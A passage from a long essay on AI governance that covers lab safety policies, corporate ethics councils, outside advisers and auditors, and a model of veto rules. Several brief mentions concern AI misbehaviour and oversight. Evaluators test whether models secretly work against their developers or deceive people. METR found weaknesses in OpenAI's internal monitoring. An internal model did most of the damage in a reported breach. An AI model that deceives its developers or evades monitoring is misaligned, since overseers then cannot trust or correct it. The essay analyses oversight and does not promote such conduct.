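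A promise to stop is most useful when it is hard to keep, but a company may be able to drop it before then. Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not make its own models acceptably safe. Its policy allowed the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust, and in February 2026 the board used that power to drop the commitment before the company ever had to keep it. The trustees could not veto the change, and their advice does not appear to be public.

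The change may have been wise, and a policy that nobody could change would also be dangerous. Anthropic used the same procedure two months later to give the Trust more control over outside reviews, and OpenAI is rewriting its framework because the old one did not anticipate the breach. But a lab can weaken a rule as easily as it can strengthen it. If a board can stop a release only because a policy requires it to, whoever can amend the policy has the final say over the release. Credit Suisse's managers, for example, raised the limits on Archegos when its positions grew too large, so they never had to override anyone.

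At OpenAI, the leaders who approve releases also approve changes to the Preparedness Framework. The SSC may be able to stop them, since the 2025 agreements give it the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. But as Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI has never published the contract or explained what "safety and security" covers, so outsiders can't tell whether the new framework needs the committee's consent. The critics also want confirmation that the committee will keep its rights if OpenAI goes public, as it plans to.

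The promises to the attorneys general are harder to undo than anything in either lab's safety policy. For example, OpenAI needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the company's mission, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees, which leaves the attorneys general time to object. If Bonta wins his lawsuit, a judge could go further and order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and neither of OpenAI's boards could vote to relax the order.

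## Do internal ethics councils change what is released?

The labs' safety frameworks leave out some harms, such as police surveillance, so people worried about those harms need another way to reach the people who decide. At large technology companies, this is often an ethics council, a standing internal committee that reviews products and their uses for harm to people and society.

Microsoft's and Google's councils have changed products and turned away a few customers. Neither company has shown how often this happens, or how many of the changes its engineers would have made anyway.

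### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses reviews

In 2016 Microsoft set up Aether, a committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts that advises its leaders on AI. Aether started a programme to review "sensitive uses", which the new Office of Responsible AI took over in 2019. According to Microsoft's *Governing AI*, employees must report a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, injure them physically or psychologically, or restrict their human rights.

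Microsoft's training course *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* follows one case through an earlier version of the process. A law enforcement agency wanted face recognition to check drivers at traffic stops, speed up prison check-in and identify prisoners as they moved around. An employee reported all three uses through a central form. A "Responsible AI Champ", who advises colleagues in one part of the company, then gathered the facts with the Office and looked for earlier decisions on similar cases.

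They sent the case to an Aether working group, which refused to support using the technology in traffic stops because a mistaken match could lead to a wrongful arrest. The group allowed a trial inside the prisons, provided that people kept control of the system and that the agency trained its staff and came back to Microsoft before using the technology for anything else.

The Office's Sensitive Uses team now runs the reviews. Its members include engineers, lawyers and social scientists, and it takes the hardest cases to a wider panel of Microsoft's experts. The team can set requirements that a project must meet before it goes ahead, which amounts to a veto over routine cases. According to the course, senior leaders decide novel cases with a large impact. Microsoft describes no separate appeals process, so a project team that objects to its requirements would presumably appeal to the same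 executives, who are also responsible for sales.

The team had processed more than 600 cases by May 2023 and more than 1,900 by June 2026, including over 450 in the final twelve months, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). More than 30% of those recent cases involved agents or similar systems that act with some independence. Nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features also went through a more general review that year.

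Microsoft gives examples of sales it has refused, but not the total number. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* summarises two that the company's president, Brad Smith, has described. One customer was a Californian police force that wanted to scan the face of anyone its officers pulled over. The other wanted face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, which rates political liberty, considers not free.

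The Californian case appears to be the one in the training course, but the two accounts end differently. Smith said that Microsoft turned the deal down. According to the course, Microsoft explained its concerns and the customer decided not to pursue the traffic stops. Both may be true, so the same event could be recorded as a refusal or as a customer's change of mind.

### What the reviews changed

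Most reviews seem to end in conditions on the release. Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice, for example, makes a synthetic copy of a person's voice, which can help someone about to lose theirs but can also help a fraudster. Microsoft attributes several limits on the product to its reviews. Customers have to apply for access and name an acceptable use, and the speaker has to consent. These limits turn away some paying customers, so they are better evidence of the reviews' influence than a new warning label would be.

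Another review covered Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiologist's report and might include findings the radiologist never made. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says the product team added the feature's safeguards to meet the reviewers' requirements. The feature stays off until a radiologist asks for a draft, and the draft can't enter a patient's record until the radiologist approves it. By the end of a public trial, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with at most minor edits. More than a quarter needed heavier editing or were unusable, which suggests the approval step mattered.

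The effect of Microsoft's ethics review of Copilot Cowork is harder to judge. Cowork is an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, and it asks for approval before sending anything unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft offered it to a limited group in March 2026 and released it generally in June. A product team might have added the approval step without an ethics review, since few customers want an assistant that sends emails unasked. Microsoft also chose which cases to describe and doesn't show the first designs.

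Some changes also came after release. In 2022 Microsoft restricted face recognition services it was already selling and began to withdraw features meant to read emotions. Natasha Crampton, who leads its Office of Responsible AI, cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft restricts facial recognition services, sunsets facial analysis*. Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India showed that a compulsory review works only if people submit to it.

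### Google's reviews under its AI principles

Google began reviewing projects in 2018, after the Maven protests led it to publish its AI principles. Any team could ask for advice, and the reviewers also looked through planned products and research papers. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* compares their method to case law, because each decision could become a precedent for later ones. The reviewers decided whether Google should pursue a project, but a council of senior executives decided when a project affected several products.

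Google reported more than 100 reviews in the first six months or so. Most projects passed, but Google modified some, such as research on recognising speech from lip movements, and held back a few, including a general-purpose face recognition service. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) says the company withheld that service despite the potential business. Amazon and Microsoft were selling similar services at the time, so Google probably gave up revenue.

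Internal review can also suppress criticism. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said it accepted her resignation. Google later changed its research review process to make it more consistent and transparent.

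In early 2024, Google restructured the team that reviewed its products. The team had carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of Bard, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Digital Watch Observatory's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that the team's founder, Jen Gennai, left the role and that Google moved 90% of the staff to its trust and safety team. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

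The move may have done some good, since trust and safety staff work on products every day. Google has also kept a formal check on launches. Its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and expert reviews of the applications built on them. But reviewers can only apply the principles that management gives them. When Google negotiated its classified Pentagon contract, for example, a reviewer could no longer cite the company's old pledge against building weapons.

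### The people who do the work

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people in Silicon Valley whose job was to deal with ethical problems. These "ethics owners" worked among colleagues who trusted talented engineers to make good decisions, expected technology to solve most problems, and assumed that the market set the limits on what companies could do. The researchers warned that ethics work could adapt to those beliefs instead of challenging them.

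Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). They found that companies most often acted in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity or the threat of regulation. Many practitioners had little support, and their employers rewarded other work.

Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila reached a similar conclusion in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on interviews with about two dozen people. Their interviewees struggled to get attention from colleagues rushing to launch a product, and to show results in companies that ran on numerical targets. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Those who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups. A few months later, Google broke up its review team in the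 kind of reorganisation the interviewees had described.

These studies are small, and frustrated employees may have been more willing to talk. Interviews also can't show whether the products got better. But the three groups of researchers describe much the same weakness: the reviewer needs the product team's cooperation more than the team needs the reviewer's.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) examines a common arrangement in which product teams manage their own risks, a second group challenges them, and internal auditors check both. An ethics council belongs to the second group. Critics have pointed out that this group may be too close to the product teams that make the money, and may not realise that it sees only what those teams choose to show it. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the arrangement reduces risk.

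### Research ethics boards and hospital committees

Medicine has a much longer record of ethics review. In the United States, a research ethics board must approve most federally funded studies on people. The board has at least five members, including someone from outside science and someone from outside the institution. A university's officials can stop a study the board has approved, but they can't approve one it has refused. No AI company's ethics council is known to have a veto that strong.

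The boards are slow and often disagree. Lee Green and colleagues (2006) sought approval for the same observational study at 43 clinics for American veterans. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286, and the whole process used about 4,680 hours of staff time. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky.

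Some of this variation may reflect local conditions, but boards also disagree about much more dangerous proposals. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, sent three boards the same fake proposal to study a made-up gel that surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens. Two boards rejected it and the third approved it.

There is little evidence on whether the boards prevent harm. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies of American boards and learned much about how the boards work and vary, but very little about whether they protect participants. A board can miss a danger when it relies on what the researcher tells it. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study that a board at Johns Hopkins University had approved. Papers from the 1950s had linked the chemical to lung damage, but the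 researcher's search missed them.

Hospital ethics committees have less power, since they usually only advise doctors and families, but researchers have tested their effects in randomised trials. Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues (2003) studied 551 intensive-care patients at seven hospitals whose treatment had led to disputes over values. They offered an ethics consultation to a randomly chosen half. Offering consultations made no difference to how many patients died. Among those who died in hospital, patients in the consultation group spent about three fewer days there, and 87% of the doctors, nurses and relatives involved said the consultation had helped.

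A later trial, by William Andereck and colleagues (2014), sent ethicists to long-stay patients without waiting for a dispute and found no such reduction. The two trials suggest that advice can change a decision without a veto, at least when people already disagree and want help. They are weaker evidence about a product team that sees no problem and has a launch date.

### Public relations or early changes?

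Critics often dismiss corporate ethics councils as public relations. Defenders reply that councils mostly change products early, so that few projects get far enough to be refused.

Some evidence supports the critics' view that these councils exist for show. Microsoft and Google both refused to sell some kinds of face recognition when the technology was already drawing heavy public criticism, and Smith described Microsoft's refusals while arguing for regulation. The practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed also said their companies responded mainly to outside pressure. But a council that existed only for show would have little reason to limit sales of Custom Neural Voice, which few people have heard of.

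Some evidence also supports the defenders. The team behind Copilot for Security, a tool for people who defend computer networks, asked for a review early in development, and Microsoft says the review led to clearer warnings against relying too much on the tool. Stanford University required scientists to put their AI research through an ethics review before they received certain grants. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021) found that 58% of the researchers who answered a survey felt the review had influenced their project's design. This figure is self-reported and doesn't distinguish small changes from large ones.

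Reviews probably do change products early, then, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether the changes are large. The number of refusals would not settle it. If a council refused five of 450 projects, or about 1%, it might be approving almost anything. Or staff might have learned what it would refuse and stopped proposing it. Other records would be more useful:

| What to record | If councils are mostly public relations | If they mostly change products early |
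|---|---|---|
| The first design and the released one | Differences mainly in wording and paperwork | Differences that outside experts consider important |
| When the review began | Timing makes little difference | Earlier reviews lead to bigger changes |
| Projects that teams withdrew | Few, for commercial reasons | More, after a reviewer objected |
| Conditions that would cost money | Executives usually waive them | Most survive until launch |

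Harm after release also matters, but simply comparing reviewed projects with others would mislead, because the riskiest projects get the closest review. A company could compare projects that barely met the criteria for review with projects that barely missed them, as economists compared banks on either side of the Dodd–Frank threshold. Microsoft has hundreds of reviewed cases a year and thousands of others, but its criteria depend on judgment and have no exact cut-off.

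A more convincing test would be an experiment in which a company reviewed every moderately risky project, but chose at random whether to do so at the design stage or shortly before launch. Experts who did not know the timing could compare the finished products, and the company could record how many weeks each review added. Microsoft is building internal tools that combine risk assessments, test results and incident reports, so it may soon have most of the data it would need.

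## What can outside advisers and auditors add?

Outsiders can tell a lab things its own staff might hesitate to say, and they can check claims that the public would otherwise have to take on trust. But they usually see only what the lab shows them, and the lab seldom has to do what they recommend.

An adviser gives an opinion on what a company should do, as when a psychologist tells a lab that its chatbot may harm lonely teenagers. An evaluator inspects things by testing a model, reading records or interviewing staff. An auditor, strictly speaking, inspects them against an existing written standard, such as the lab's own safety framework. Companies use these words loosely, and most "audits" of AI labs so far have had no fixed standard.

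### Google's council and Axon's board

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight people who would meet four times a year to discuss the ethics of its AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

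There was a case for including James, because the public has little reason to trust a council's advice on values if all its members agree with the company's engineers. But Google had picked the members itself, so it could not cite an independent process when staff objected. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that a separate committee with enough time and expertise should often choose the first members.

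Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018. In its best-known early recommendation, in 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed not to sell it.

In 2022 Axon's advisory board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced, without consulting the board, that it would develop such drones for schools. The company paused the project within days amid heavy criticism, but nine board members still resigned.

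Axon did not permanently follow even the advice it had accepted. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing its body cameras with face recognition.

### OpenAI's advisers on well-being

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of researchers and clinicians to advise the company on healthy use of its products, especially by teenagers. OpenAI had already consulted some of them about which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a child seemed to be in distress. The company added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." That December, OpenAI announced plans for a similar advisory group of security specialists, the Frontier Risk Council.

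On 14 October 2025, the day OpenAI introduced the well-being council, Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. He had not told his staff first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

All eight members of the council opposed the plan. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that they warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly get access. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot.

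OpenAI kept working on the feature. The warning about minors was well founded, because at one point the company's age check mistook about 12% of underage users for adults. The Decoder reports about 100 million underage weekly users, so that error rate could have let in about 12 million. By March 2026 OpenAI had postponed the launch indefinitely, though it said the feature was still coming.

The council may have contributed to that delay, but so may the faulty age check or employees such as Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed the plan before OpenAI dismissed her. Outsiders can't tell, because they learned of the council's advice from a newspaper and OpenAI is not known to have published a reply. The council's clearest influence has been on parental controls. OpenAI had already decided to build them and wanted help with the details.

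### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta gave outsiders more power than any of these companies did, but over a much narrower matter. Its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, can order the company to restore or remove a particular post, and Meta has promised to comply unless doing so would break the law. The board can only make recommendations on wider policy, and Meta must answer them publicly.

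In 2023 the Oversight Board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but left the accounts open.

By the Oversight Board's count in late 2025, Meta had carried out, or was making progress on, about three-quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations. That is a good record for advice, though the figure includes unfinished work and gives small requests the same weight as large ones. Meta did not consult the board before ending its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, one of its biggest policy changes in years.

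A single post matters very little to Meta's business, which helps explain why the company was willing to give up the final say. A two-month delay to a flagship model would cost a lab far more. A lab might still let outsiders decide something narrow, such as whether its age check works well enough to offer adult content.

### Designing a council

Schuett and colleagues go through the choices a company faces when it sets up such a council, starting with what the council should be responsible for. They consider the release of a model one of the most important points at which to intervene, but a council could also advise the directors, commission outside tests or hear from whistleblowers. A council can also do harm, because other teams may check less thoroughly if they expect it to catch their mistakes.

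Council members can disagree with the company more freely if the council chooses its own later members and the company can't remove anyone over a decision it dislikes. The council also needs the right to call its own meetings, because official ones can be infrequent. Axon's board had only two a year.

Axon paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. Meta's Oversight Board has had a budget of about $20 million a year, and Meta pays several years' worth in advance through a trust, so it can't easily cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling. Good information is harder to guarantee than funding, because a company may withhold a document, send it late or bury the important part in a long report, sometimes without meaning to. Schuett and colleagues therefore suggest that members build relationships with a few trusted employees.

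A council can have binding powers if it is a separate legal body that has a contract with the company. Even then, the company could break the contract and face the legal consequences. A council that only advises has to rely on persuasion and on the publicity it can create by publishing its opinion or resigning.

| Body | Remit | Who chose the first members | What it published | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
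| Google's council, 2019 | Ethics of Google's AI | Google | Nothing | Advice |
| Axon's board, 2018–22 | Police technology | Axon | Two annual reports | Advice |
| OpenAI's well-being council, since 2025 | Effects on users' mental health | OpenAI | Nothing known | Advice |
| Meta's Oversight Board, since 2020 | Posts and content policy | A committee formed for the purpose | Decisions, with reasons | Binding on single posts, otherwise advice |

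### Drug advisers who vote in public

The strongest evidence on outside advice comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The members receive evidence from the FDA and the manufacturer, question both in public, and vote simultaneously so that nobody can copy the chair. Each member then explains their vote. The FDA doesn't have to follow the committee's vote.

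The FDA usually follows the recommendations of its advisory committees. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) compared the votes at 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 with the FDA's later actions, and found that the agency departed from its advisers 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, the FDA was stricter than the committee. It was more likely to depart from the committee's recommendation when the members disagreed, while media coverage and public comments made no clear difference.

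Joseph Daval and colleagues (2023) studied FDA advisory committees' votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency followed 88% of them. When it disagreed with a committee about a new drug, it usually approved one the committee had opposed. It approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported and a third of those they opposed.

The results seem to conflict, partly because the studies counted different things. Zhang and colleagues included medical devices as well as drugs. Timing can also change the count, because the FDA may reject a drug and approve it years later, after another trial. If a study counts only the eventual approval, the FDA will appear to have followed a favourable vote or gone against an unfavourable one. Neither study shows whether the committees or the agency made better judgments.

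A lab would probably overrule its advisers in favour of release more often than the FDA does, because a lab loses sales whenever it waits. The FDA has an incentive to be cautious, since people blame a regulator when it approves a harmful drug but seldom notice when a good drug arrives late.

The best-known dispute concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. The company stopped two large trials in 2019 because it expected them to fail, but fuller data from one of them then showed a small benefit at a high dose. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven members who voted said no, and one was uncertain.

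The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 on different grounds, reasoning that the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked with Daval on the 2023 study.

The vote didn't prevent the approval, but it gave others a reason to look closely. Several large hospitals declined to offer the drug. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for it only in clinical trials. A congressional investigation criticised the FDA's unusually close work with Biogen. The company gave up the drug in 2024.

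OpenAI's council was just as united about adult content, but nobody outside could respond until its advice leaked. If OpenAI had published the vote, it would have faced pressure to explain why it was continuing, and parents could have weighed its answer against the experts' warning. Publishing advice also stops a company from boasting that it consulted experts while hiding what they said.

Some advice about AI has to stay secret for security reasons, but a council could still publish the question, the vote and most of its reasons. Publishing votes also doesn't help when a decision never goes to the advisers. The FDA largely chooses when to hold meetings of its advisers, and Daval and colleagues counted 50 in 2012 but only 18 in 2021.

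### From testing models to inspecting companies

Evaluators depend less than advisers on a company's description of its own product. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI writes that it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Before GPT-5's release, outside groups examined whether the model could deceive people, plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. Such tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but they provide little evidence of how a lab uses the model internally or how its staff respond to an alarm.

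In early 2026 METR began examining companies as well as models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies provided their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which of their secrets could appear in the public version. METR designed the review to happen periodically, whether or not a company is about to launch anything.

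After investigating the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach, METR also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for weaknesses and found several new ones, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). An adviser could hardly have found such weaknesses from a briefing.

### Altman's promise

On 12 September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI, with desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. Anthropic had made a similar commitment shortly before.

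The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, responded within a week. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the forum wanted evaluators to have the same access to systems, data and workspaces as a company's own assessors. The forum also asked for access to the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among the signatories.

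OpenAI's next announcement, on 22 September, was vaguer. The company named no partners and said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026). But it offered to let them assess models during training as well as just before launch, which would give OpenAI more time to act on what they found. The company also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

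On 16 November OpenAI named four groups that would work inside the company:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward | A second assessment, of monitoring, under discussion |
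| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The access is much narrower than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach was one OpenAI never meant to release.

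Contact with employees is also limited. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

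An evaluator who could read the internal chat and talk freely to on-call staff might have put together what OpenAI's teams each knew before the Hugging Face breach. But an employee who thinks a manager is making a mistake will probably be less frank if the evaluator has to tell the company about the conversation.

OpenAI has reasons for these limits. Any outsider with full access could leak the company's secrets, and an employee's offhand remark may be wrong. Apollo can therefore publish what it learns from staff only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo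 Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as essential.

Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and it can take concerns about its working conditions directly to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. This term could turn out to be more important than the desks and badges, because directors who can halt a release will see findings that managers haven't edited.

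That evidence may still arrive after a model is released. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day after it announced the programme and weeks before Transluce was due to start. None of the four groups is known to have the power to delay a release until its work is finished.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. After they were dismissed, Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI might use their case to end its work with METR or restrict auditors' access. OpenAI kept working with METR, and there is no good evidence that the dismissals caused the limits on auditors' access.

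### Secrecy

Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and METR used it to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

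METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to tell readers when they rested on evidence it couldn't show. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers therefore learned that a well-informed outsider doubted part of Anthropic's assessment, although they had to take much of the reasoning on trust. The review came out in November, nearly four months after the date of the models it assessed.

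An earlier arrangement gave Anthropic even more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic allowed them to publish without redactions, but such a veto can still distort the public record. If evaluators wrote ten reviews and a company blocked the four most critical, the public would see six fairly favourable ones and might never know about the rest. Readers are much better protected when an evaluator may disclose what the company removed.

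### Who pays

Evaluators also need the lab's cooperation, and often its money. Even an unpaid evaluator may worry about displeasing the lab. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI will provide computing, devices and office space. Transluce also hopes to return in 2027 for a fuller assessment, which OpenAI could presumably refuse.

Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work may well make the models safer, but it is a weak check on the company.

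Anthropic writes that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Constantin reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Spread evenly, $1 billion would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, so the firm could survive without it. The partners in charge of the account might still be reluctant to lose it. Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government funds, but neither exists yet.

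An experiment in India suggests that this would help. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system on a randomly chosen group of these factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

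Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the source of the auditors' pay can't explain all of the improvement. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than a model's honesty, on which two careful evaluators may disagree.

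### Compulsory audits

Most outside inspection of AI labs is still voluntary, though governments have begun to press for more. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

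The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard. OpenAI says its November programme meets its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible. If the White House agrees, a lab may be able to satisfy the accord with short pilots whose terms it largely sets itself.

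An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. A yearly audit can't examine every model before launch, so it is better suited to checking, for example, whether the lab ran the tests its safety framework requires and whether the results reached the people who approved each release. Because such an audit would measure the lab against its own framework, a lab with a weak framework could pass easily.

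A legal duty reduces an auditor's dependence on the lab's goodwill. OpenAI can choose not to invite Transluce back, but a developer covered by the Illinois law will need an auditor every year. If the developer can choose and pay that auditor, it can still look for a more agreeable one, as Gujarat's factories could.

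## How do veto rules trade missed dangers against needless delay?

If a lab gives its safety team, its board and an outside evaluator a veto each, it will release fewer dangerous models than if only one of them has a veto, but it will also delay more safe ones. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the reviewers make mistakes and how much worse a missed danger is than a needless delay.

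### A model of approval rules

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone in a chain approves it, so each person has a veto. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead as soon as any one person approves it. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they added committees, in which a project needs approval from at least k of the n members.

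Suppose a committee of n members accepts a project if at least k of them approve it, and each member approves with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that exactly j members approve is C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. Adding this up for every j from k to n gives the chance that the committee accepts the project. Raising k without changing n makes the committee less likely to accept a bad project, but also less likely to accept a good one.

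Suppose, using made-up figures, that each of a lab's reviewers passes a safe release with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.3. A single reviewer would then stop 10% of safe releases and miss 30% of dangerous ones.

Suppose three reviewers each have a veto, and each independently approves 90% of safe releases and 30% of dangerous ones. All three approve a safe release 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, so the lab needlessly stops 27.1% of safe releases. They all approve a dangerous one only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time.

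If a majority of the three decides, a release also gets through when exactly two of them pass it. This raises a safe release's chance of passing by 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3 percentage points, which reduces needless stops to 2.8%. It also raises a dangerous release's chance of passing by 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9 percentage points, which increases missed dangers to 21.6%.

The last two columns of the table assume that 5% of proposed releases are dangerous, or 50 in every 1,000.

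| Rule | Safe releases stopped | Dangerous releases missed | Needless stops per 1,000 proposals | Missed dangers per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three can approve | 0.1% | 65.7% | 1 | 33 |
| One reviewer | 10% | 30% | 95 | 15 |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 21.6% | 27 | 11 |
| Three vetoes | 27.1% | 2.7% | 257 | 1.4 |
| Four of five must approve | 8.1% | 3.1% | 77 | 1.5 |
| Five vetoes | 41.0% | 0.2% | 389 | 0.1 |

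Compared with the majority rule, three vetoes cause about 231 more needless stops (950 × 0.243) and prevent about 9.5 missed dangers (50 × 0.189), or about 24.4 needless stops for each missed danger prevented. The vetoes are therefore better only if one missed danger is worse than about 24 needless stops.

The two rules give different results only when two reviewers pass a release and the third objects. That happens about 240 times in 1,000, and about 4% of those releases are dangerous. A lab choosing between the rules is deciding whether to launch a model that has about a 4% chance of being dangerous.

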